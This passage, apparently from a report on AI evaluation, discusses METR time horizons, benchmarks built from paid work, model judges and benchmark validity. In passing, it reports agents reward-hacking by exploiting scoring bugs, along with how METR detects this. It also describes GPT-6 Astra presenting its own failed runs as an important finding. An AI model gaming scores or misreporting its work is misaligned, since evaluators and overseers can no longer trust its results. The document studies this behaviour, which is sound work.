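The exponential trend is an empirical finding, not a product of the fitting procedure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* points out that release dates are used only to place the finished estimates on the chart. METR found that an exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It considers an S-shaped curve a poor choice while growth shows no sign of slowing. The early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences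 in the data can change the predicted ceiling enormously.

Training compute has also grown exponentially, so it might explain the trend. Whitfill and colleagues found that compute had historically grown three- to fourfold a year, about the same as time horizons, which grow 3.3-fold a year when they double every seven months. If horizons depend on compute in this way, slower growth in spending would slow their growth too. But any two quantities that grow steadily will appear to move together, and the match is weaker for the recent period, when horizons have doubled every 3.6 months, or grown tenfold a year.

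A real law relating time horizon to compute would require measuring horizons for models of different sizes from one family, trained with one recipe. Small models could do only the very shortest tasks, so the suite would need many more of these. Compute could also be linked to horizons indirectly, through the capability scores of Ho and colleagues, which track compute within a model family and also track time horizons, but each step would add error.

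The recent acceleration may have a narrow cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Laboratories have deliberately worked on both, and both suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's original suite consists almost entirely of checkable tasks.

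### Errors in the human times

The horizon can't be more accurate than the human times it is based on. People made several attempts at a typical task in version 1.1, but for 29% of the tasks METR had to rely on an expert's estimate. The problem is worst for the long tasks on which the best models are now tested. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates.

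Hiring a skilled engineer for a week to time one task is expensive, and a reliable average requires several engineers. Some of them will fail, and METR averages only the successful attempts. If four people try a task and the two slowest give up, the average includes only the two fastest.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to see how much these uncertainties matter. Taking the failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Treating the human times as uncertain made the models' confidence intervals 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

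An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, because it scales every horizon equally and leaves the ratios between them unchanged. An error that affects only long tasks is more serious because it can distort the doubling time. Suppose the best horizon seems to rise from one hour to eight in a year, which is three doublings of four months each. If experts had overestimated the long tasks by a factor of two, the later horizon would really be four hours, which is two doublings of six months each.

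ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the true doubling time differs from the published one. The available data can't rule this out, and testing it would require data on who attempted which task.

METR accepts that the exact numbers are uncertain. Since 2025 it has held that the growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon, and the reanalysis supports this for errors that affect all tasks alike.

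### Whether every doubling is the same size

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a higher benchmark score shows that one model is better than another but not how much better, so it can't be used to tell whether progress is speeding up. Measuring difficulty in human working time may not solve this problem, because although two hours is twice one hour, a task that takes people twice as long need not be harder for an AI by any fixed amount.

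METR's method assumes that difficulty for an AI rises by the same amount with each doubling of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve shared by all the models. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

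To check whether the bend was an artifact of the fit, they divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. The flexible curves beat the straight line on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these models' new horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

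The same analysis produced a result more favourable to METR's chart. When the researchers rescaled each model's estimated ability and plotted it without converting it into human time, the points nearly matched METR's published horizons, and did so more closely than the researchers' own corrected horizons. METR's method may therefore measure ability well even if it converts ability into minutes badly. A bad conversion would matter little to someone comparing models, but it would matter to a reader who takes the minutes literally.

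The researchers see no reason for the relationship to stay linear for tasks longer than those in version 1.1, which go up to about 30 hours. If there is another flat stretch between one week and one month, a small improvement in ability would look like a huge jump in the horizon.

Cotra argues that long projects can usually be divided in a way that short tasks often can't. A person debugging a failing test for an hour can't hand over half the work, because each step depends on everything before it. But a team with a month-long project normally divides it into parts, writes down how they fit together, and works on several at once. Very few projects involve a year of work that can't be divided this way. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, and other agents could manage them, they might make steady progress on software projects of any size.

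Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. Work that is big but easy to divide, such as the thousand mathematics problems, would then count as short.

### A constant chance of failure

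In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for why agents fail on long tasks. Suppose that for every minute of human working time in a task, an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive material, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

p = 2^(−t/t₅₀)

This is the rule for a chain of independent steps, as in the ten-step example, with minutes in place of steps. It has one constant for each model, whereas METR's logistic curve has two. The 80% horizon must always be 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours, the two curves give these success rates:

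| Human time | Logistic curve (β = 0.6) | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% | 98% |
| 30 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

A constant failure rate per minute of human working time fits the broad pattern that METR reported in March 2025. If an agent's chance of success halved with each additional hour that a task takes a person, it would complete 95% of four-minute tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks, much like the best models of that time.

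Later results fit a constant half-life less well. With a half-life of 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 should have had an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR estimated 25. This is only moderate evidence, because METR estimates both the half-life and the 80% horizon from a logistic curve, so the curve's shape affects the comparison. The flat stretch in success rates between 2 and 30 minutes is harder to explain. A model with a half-life of 15 minutes should complete 91% of two-minute tasks and only 25% of 30-minute ones, but success rates for the models in that range did not fall that steeply.

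The strongest evidence against the simple model comes from repeated runs. If mistakes happen at random, an agent that tries a task near its half-life six times should usually succeed on some runs and fail on others. For GPT-5 on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, all six runs should agree on only 3% to 7% of tasks, but METR found that they agreed on about two-thirds. Across the whole suite, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* calculated that about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task would be unanimous if runs were independent, whereas 83% actually were.

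So the particular task matters a lot, beyond its length. Ord's idea could still hold in a weaker form, in which each task has its own failure rate for each model. Some two-hour tasks would have many more places for an agent to go wrong than others. The average success rate would then fall more slowly with task length than a single half-life implies, for the same reason that average pass@k follows a power law when a benchmark mixes easy and hard items. But this version loses much of the original's appeal, because you can no longer calculate the 99% horizon from the 50% one.

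### Clean tasks, new workers and other kinds of work

Critics object that METR's tasks are tidier than real jobs. METR agrees and gives this as one reason an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work they did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automated tests did. Messiness had less effect on the growth rate, since METR found similar but noisier trends when it separated tasks by how messy they were.

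The people who provide the timings are also new to the work. A professional who has spent years with a code base might need 30 minutes for something that takes a newcomer two hours. METR acknowledges that this probably makes its human times too long. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours. An employer who compares the horizon with an experienced employee's working day will therefore overestimate the model.

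Agents sometimes reward-hack, meaning they get a passing score without doing what the task asks, for instance by exploiting an error in the scoring program. METR searches the transcripts for signs of this by hand, with keywords and with language models. Several reviewers then check the suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary. METR removed or rewrote some tasks for version 1.1 because they were too easy to cheat on. Any undetected hacks still count as successes and make the horizon too long.

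METR also applied the method to several other fields and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A claim such as "AI can do tasks of one week" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the field.

Even within software, the trend can depend on how people estimate task times. On SWE-bench Verified, METR found a doubling time of less than three months, which it suspects is partly because the benchmark's estimates leave out the time needed to learn the code. Leaving it out shrinks the estimate for a ten-minute task by a much larger proportion than the estimate for a ten-hour one, so the estimates cover too wide a range and progress looks too fast.

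Two follow-up studies summarised in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that human time is a poor measure of difficulty for an AI in some fields. METR saw little relationship between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and doubted that a time horizon was a sound measure there. Mertens and colleagues found only a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

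The horizon is very unstable when human time only weakly predicts success. In the formula, an error of 0.5 in α moves the horizon by 0.5/β doublings, which is a factor of 1.8 if β is 0.6 but a factor of 32 if β is 0.1. An evaluator working in a new field should check the slope, β, before publishing a horizon in hours.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that models' time horizons may be much shorter on everyday work than on METR's suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their own staff gave to models. At an 80% success rate, the horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Naam's extrapolations from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. OpenAI also reported that its models do less well on its employees' tasks than on METR's original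 suite.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Naam compared the companies' figures with horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index through a past correlation, not with METR measurements of those models. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. An impossible task lowers the success rate for reasons unrelated to its length. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If further data confirm this, the doubling time on METR's suite would poorly predict how fast models become useful for ordinary work, even if models keep improving on both.

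## Tasks taken from paid work, and how they are marked

An evaluator can collect jobs that people do for pay, give an agent the same instructions and files, and report the share it completes to a professional standard, rather than convert success rates into human hours. People who know nothing about AI can understand a score of 40% on such a benchmark. But someone has to decide whether each piece of work is good enough, and the score can depend heavily on who decides and by what rule.

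### Office work in blind comparisons

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's version of this design. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, the team chose the occupations that consist mainly of computer work and whose workers earn the most in total. To decide which occupations were mainly computer work, they had GPT-4o label each occupation's tasks as digital or not, using the task lists in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.

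Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, at least 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished work of the professional who wrote it. A task takes a professional seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote that meets World Health Organization standards. In another, a supervisor at a firm of private investigators has to combine two field reports into one report on an insurance claim.

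Grading covers a subset of 220 tasks. An expert in the occupation sees the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beats or ties with the human's. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results with 47.6%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI by Brand and Burnham (2026).

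Ties count in the model's favour, so a model whose work was as good as the human's would score somewhat above 50%. If two equally good workers tied 14% of the time, each would win or tie 57% of the comparisons. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that. However, the score measures only which piece of work the expert preferred, not whether a client would have accepted either.

The grading was also less blind than intended, because a response's style could reveal which model wrote it. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Presentation affected the results too. Claude did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy, and GPT-5's win rate rose by about five percentage points when the researchers prompted it to check its formatting, among other things. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about whether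 graders thought like paying customers or reacted to appearances.

### Freelance projects and the reasonable client

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Remote Labor Index* from projects that professionals had already completed. They paid freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork an average of $41 for each old project, including the brief, the input files and the finished work. After several rounds of checking, they had 240 projects, some of them from other sources. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the means were 29 hours and $633. Much of the work is visual or audio, such as a 3D model and five animations for a set of earbuds, or an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments.

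Three evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's. Each decides whether the AI's work meets the brief as well as the professional's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the work they commissioned. The majority decides whether the project passes, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
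| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which also gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

In the first round, evaluators found 46% of the agents' work poor in quality and 36% incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files. One typical failure was a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

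Better models explain only part of the rise. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had a limit of one hour per project and little relevant software. For the mid-2026 results, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the budget ran out.

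Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time in the first round. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. High agreement about mostly bad work is therefore little evidence that evaluators would agree about work that is nearly good enough. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

### Whether anyone could have forecast the rise

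The early scores were too low to support a useful forecast. The 2.5% score was six projects out of 240, and the 4.2% score was ten. A straight line through the log odds of these two scores, extended to November 2026, gives a forecast of about 15%, but with so few successes, chance alone would make that forecast range from about 1% to about 80%.

A line from the first result through the mid-2026 one, Fable 5's 15.8%, would have predicted roughly a third for November, reasonably close to the actual 41.3%. But that is only one case, and the changes to the agents' set-up make it hard to know what the line measures.

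If a benchmark is marked automatically, evaluators can measure a low success rate more precisely by having agents attempt each item many times. Human marking makes this impractical. An evaluation takes 11.4 minutes on average, so evaluating each of 240 projects three times takes about 137 hours. A hundred attempts per project would take almost 14,000 hours to mark. Running the agents could also cost up to $1.2 million, at the usual limit of $50 per attempt.

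The index also has a second measure, which can distinguish between agents even when nearly every project fails. Evaluators compare two agents' work on the same project and say which is closer to being acceptable. Their choices determine each agent's Elo rating, the kind used in chess, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. In October 2025, Manus had a rating of 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, which implies that Manus should win about 64% of their comparisons. Newer models generally had higher ratings, so agents were improving even though almost all their work was still unacceptable.

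A forecaster could extrapolate these ratings and convert them into an automation rate, much as others forecast loss and convert it into accuracy. The conversion would be rough. Manus is rated 491 points below the human level, which implies that it should match the professional on about 6% of projects, but evaluators accepted its work on only 2.5%.

A 50% time horizon has no useful meaning here either. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken a professional, agents' success rates didn't fall for longer projects, and if anything rose slightly, so the slope β in METR's formula is close to zero or has the wrong sign. Agents still couldn't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

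The low starting score showed that agents could not yet do most of these projects, but it gave almost no information about how quickly that would change. Even so, some readers treated it as a forecast. Scale AI, the index's other developer, took the 97.5% failure rate as evidence against fears of imminent, widespread automation.

GDPval was easier to extrapolate because its scores were already in the middle of the range, where each additional success changes the log odds only a little. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the scores of OpenAI's leading models rose roughly in a straight line over time.

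### What automated tests leave out

Evaluators can avoid human marking most easily in software, because they can run the code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automated tests with a review of the whole work. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, with a 95% interval of 19 points either way.

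METR's researchers then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues. Four of the attempts had passed all the tests, but the researchers found that none was ready to merge (add to the project) without changes.

| Problem | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
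| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Code that passed the tests was more likely to have a working main function, but it had the other problems nearly as often as code that failed. Four attempts are far too few for precise percentages. Still, if test results are only weakly related to the rest of the work, the pass rate can rise a lot without a similar rise in usable code.

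Code that isn't ready to merge may still save time. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix the code that had passed, roughly a third of the time the whole job had taken. The estimates are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and METR used a simple agent without much tuning.

METR addressed some of these objections in its later study of SWE-bench Verified, which found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. The maintainers worked on the projects themselves (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, according to The Decoder) and judged code from newer models. The rejected share ranged from half to two-thirds depending on the model, LeadDev reports. The study also found weaker evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose more slowly than the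 automated score, according to a summary on daily.dev. If that is right, even an accurate forecast of the automated score would overestimate how quickly agents' code becomes usable.

Such a difference would be plausible, because developers also use automated tests to train models, and tests that check only output don't reward documentation or readable code.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that maintainers write them to check one particular change, so a correct solution that works differently may fail. Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified's items were flawed in some way. The automated score therefore contains errors in both directions, although in METR's comparisons the undeserved passes clearly outweighed the undeserved failures.

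### Rubrics and Epoch AI's own work

A rubric is a list of requirements that a marker checks one by one. It can include things no test can check, such as whether a chart is easy to read, and it allows partial credit. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics for the Remote Labor Index but gave them up because work could meet every requirement and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, where it is hard to write down everything that matters.

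Epoch AI also uses a rubric, but has people apply it. Its researchers collected tasks they regularly do, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and graded models by the standards they use for employees. The first round tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

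In the November 2026 round, Hong found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the main findings.

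A model can meet 82% of the requirements and still fail every task, because missing one requirement fails the whole task, just as one error can fail a ten-step task. If a task had ten independent requirements, a model that met each one 82% of the time would meet all ten 14% of the time. At 65% per requirement, it would meet all ten 1.3% of the time. A smooth rise in the rubric score could therefore be followed by a rapid rise in the number of finished tasks.

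The requirements a model misses may also be the difficult ones. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a low token limit that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A mistake like this can make a report worthless, although it may lower the rubric score by only a few points.

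Hong and colleagues had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can already do keeps the benchmark difficult, but then "no model met the standard on any task" describes only the tasks that remain. An evaluator who wants to track automation over time should keep counting the removed tasks.

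These results come from one small organisation whose staff chose the tasks, wrote the standards and marked the work. The staff know best what good work looks like there, but people at another firm might weigh the same faults differently.

The pass mark can affect a model's score as much as the quality of its work does. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study in which people graded AI work from 1 to 9. In late 2025, models reached a grade of 7, defined as usable without edits, on about 65% of tasks. When the required grade was 9, for superior work, their chance of success never exceeded 50%, however long the task. Someone could report either figure as the share of work AI can do.

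Few benchmarks report how people score when marked the same way. For *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from an accounting benchmark. Their accuracy averaged about 37% and ranged from 0% to about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours.

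If the benchmark had been published with only a model's score of 50%, readers would have assumed that the model was worse than a person. But the study covers only four tasks, all well defined and of medium length, and junior staff normally have a supervisor to ask. It also comes from Mercor, the company that made the benchmark. Scores on the Remote Labor Index are also hard to compare with a person's, because its standard is the original freelancer's work. A second competent freelancer would probably not match the first on every project, so 100% may be more than an ordinary professional would score.

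### Model judges

Expert marking is slow. In GDPval, experts took more than an hour on average to make each comparison, and they made nine for each of the 220 tasks. Marking one model therefore took about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to make the same comparisons. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The difference is small partly because the experts disagreed so often. But a judge can agree with people nearly as often as they agree with each other and still consistently favour one kind of work. Averaging over hundreds of comparisons tends to cancel out random disagreements between experts, but it doesn't remove a consistent preference.

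The Center for AI Safety's attempt to automate its marking shows how large such an error can become. Its judge was an agent that inspected the files in the relevant applications and decided whether a client would accept the work. The developers adjusted one threshold until the judge's acceptance rate for four earlier models was close to the human markers' rate of 3.3%, then applied the judge to two newer models.

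| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still put the models in nearly the right order (rank correlation 0.90), so it was useful for comparing them but not for estimating what share of the work clients would accept. As with the errors in METR's human times, a bias that changes from older to newer models is worse for forecasting than a constant one. A judge that is accurate for old models but scores new ones too high makes progress look faster than it is.

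This is partly because judging such work requires many of the same skills as doing it. One brief asked for an architectural model and realistic pictures of a bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't made from the model. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and examine the model, and agents still struggle to operate 3D software.

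Models may also rate work like their own too highly. In Epoch AI's November round, they rated their own output above better work by people. An evaluator can reduce this problem by using a different company's model as the judge, but different models may still share some biases.

Model judges do better when the rubric is factual. *APEX-Agents* (2026) is a Mercor benchmark of 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and a model checks each answer against a list of separate factual requirements. Brand and Burnham consider this reasonable because the requirements involve little subjective judgment. The method resembles answer matching, in which a model given a reference answer marked short answers very accurately. But about 90% of the APEX-Agents tasks ask for a text response, so the method has had little testing on the designs, videos and long documents that are hardest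 to mark.

For work of that kind, an evaluator could have a model judge mark everything and have people mark a random sample of each new model's work. Comparing the two sets of marks on the sample would show how far off the judge was for that model, and would cost much less than marking everything by hand.

### How much paid work the benchmarks cover

A benchmark also has to leave out jobs that are hard to mark or to supply as a set of files. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see the result, such as improving a website's position in search results. GDPval leaves out work that depends on private data, special software or unwritten knowledge. It also gives the model everything it needs in the prompt, although finding out what a job requires can be a large part of doing it. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues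 removed some of that context.

*APEX-Agents* surrounds the relevant files with unrelated ones to make its tasks more realistic. To guide the choice of tasks, it also surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers about how they spend their time. They spent 47% of it on the core activities of the job and the rest on meetings, messages, administration, learning and unproductive time. Testing only the core tasks therefore leaves more than half of those working hours unmeasured. Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and *APEX-Agents* would mean people delegate much more of their work, not that AI could replace whole professions.

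Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, tries to measure how much paid work existing benchmarks leave out. It uses a language model to match each prompt in 29 benchmarks to tasks in O\*NET, which lists 18,797 tasks in 923 occupations. A task counts as covered if at least five prompts match it. Only 924 tasks (4.9%) were covered, and only 208 occupations had any covered tasks. Six of the 22 job families had none. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

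| Job family | Occupations with a covered task |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 |
| Management | 21 of 56 |
| Science | 15 of 60 |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |

Coverage was better in occupations with a larger total wage bill. The benchmarks covered many of the lawyers' tasks that AI is likely to affect, but hardly any of the similar tasks that legal secretaries and court clerks do.

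Mercor has a commercial interest in this result, because it supplies experts who build such benchmarks and offers to help fill the gaps. Its selection rules also make coverage look lower than it is. The list leaves out benchmarks that leading models have saturated, limits the number from each job family, and includes only those in which an agent carries out a task. These omissions alone seem unlikely to explain a figure as low as 4.9%, but the figure is not a precise estimate, and Mercor calls its figures provisional.

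O\*NET's list of tasks is also incomplete. Stanford researchers interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O\*NET (Nordqvist, 2026, *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*). A benchmark that covers every O\*NET task in an occupation could still miss some of what workers in that occupation do.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue against choosing benchmark tasks by share of GDP or by O\*NET category, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields and many jobs don't justify the price of the best models. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity, finance and biology. This selection makes sense for tracking the most advanced uses of AI, but we can learn little from it about how AI will affect jobs such as court clerk.

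The choice of tasks can also change which model looks better. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx despite doing badly at software engineering, but scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's own work. A company choosing between the two models would learn more from trying both on a sample of its own work than from either ranking.

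## Checking that an evaluation measures what it claims to measure

A company that only wants to know whether a model can do the company's tasks can test it on those tasks. Most benchmark builders make broader claims, such as that their items measure reasoning or safety, which nobody can observe directly. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence and personality. They support claims about these traits with several kinds of evidence, and evaluators can collect the same kinds for AI benchmarks.

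| Kind of evidence | Question | Check on an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the whole ability? | List the parts of the ability and count the items for each |
| Convergent | Do tests of the same ability agree? | Run the same models on another such test and correlate the scores |
| Discriminant | Do tests of other abilities agree less? | Correlate the scores with tests of something else |
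| Criterion | Does the score predict an outcome outside the test? | Compare scores with, say, how much of a model's work clients accept |
| Consequences | What happens once people act on the score? | After developers start training for the test, see whether their gains carry over to new items |

It is hardest to show that a benchmark's content covers what it claims to measure when the claim is about "general" ability. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that any benchmark is a finite collection made for particular purposes, so it can't support claims about ability in general. They compare general benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that promises to show everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots and a room for things you find on a wall, but the door labelled "Everything Else" leads back outside.

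Convergent and discriminant evidence should be considered together. If a new mathematics benchmark ranks models in the same order as older ones, that is good evidence that it measures mathematical ability, unless a history trivia test also ranks them in that order. In that case, the scores may reflect something much broader than mathematics.

### How often benchmark builders check

To review 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model then narrowed them to 522. A team of 29 experts read those papers, dropped the unsuitable ones and answered 21 questions about each of the rest.

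Most papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. For 27.0% of the benchmarks, the builders chose at least some items because they were easy to get. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About half (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, but the standard was low, since an argument that the design suits users' needs could count. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others of the same kind, which is the first step towards convergent evidence.

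These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers independently, and their agreement was 0.52 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences, some of which are very influential.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the ability, state what the definition leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
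2. Measure only that ability. If answers need a strict format, test separately whether models can produce it.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of tasks. Exam questions for people without calculators use convenient numbers, so they don't show how a model copes with awkward ones.
4. When reusing an older dataset, explain the changes and compare results on both versions.
5. Prepare for contamination by keeping some items private and checking whether models have seen the others.
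6. Report sample sizes and uncertainty, and compare models statistically.
7. Study the errors to see whether models fail for lack of the ability or for some other reason.
8. Explain why the tasks and the scoring fit the definition, and why the ability matters in practice.

They applied the list to GSM8K and judged it a generally valid test of school mathematics. They were less comfortable with treating it as a test of logical reasoning, because its makers say the difficulty comes partly from reading comprehension. Nobody had measured how much each skill contributes, and the original GSM8K paper doesn't analyze errors.

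### Whether tests of the same ability agree

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran the convergent and discriminant checks on a large scale. They tested 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. They removed eight benchmarks because of saturation or formatting problems, then compared how the rest ranked the models.

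Capability benchmarks passed the first check but mostly failed the second. Two reasoning benchmarks usually ranked models similarly, but a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often agreed just as closely. Safety benchmarks did badly even on the first check. Benchmarks for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content often agreed only weakly with others of the same kind, and some pairs ranked the models in nearly unrelated or even opposite orders. A word like "bias" may cover several unrelated things, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made.

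Benchmarks also tended to rank models similarly when they were marked the same way. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format (multiple choice, exact matching or a model judge) predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. For instance, the rankings from a multiple-choice test of refusal were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal tests with written answers.

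The same data can show when a single benchmark is mislabeled. In one item from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons carelessly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters in practice because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

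The check can also confirm that an evaluation measures what it claims to measure. Scores on OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, correlated far more strongly with scores on other tests of over-refusal than with any group of capability tests.

High correlations between different abilities are harder to interpret. Among schoolchildren of all ages, height correlates with vocabulary because both grow with age. Large models likewise tend to beat small ones at almost everything, so reasoning and knowledge scores would rise together even if the two abilities were separate. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't correct for this.

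### Separating abilities from model size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, tries to make that correction. Psychologists usually look for abilities with a factor model:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one test-taker's scores, f is a shorter list of hidden abilities (factors), and e is the error specific to each test. L contains the loadings, which measure how much each test depends on each ability. Two mathematics tests should have high loadings on the same factor, and a history test should have a low loading on it.

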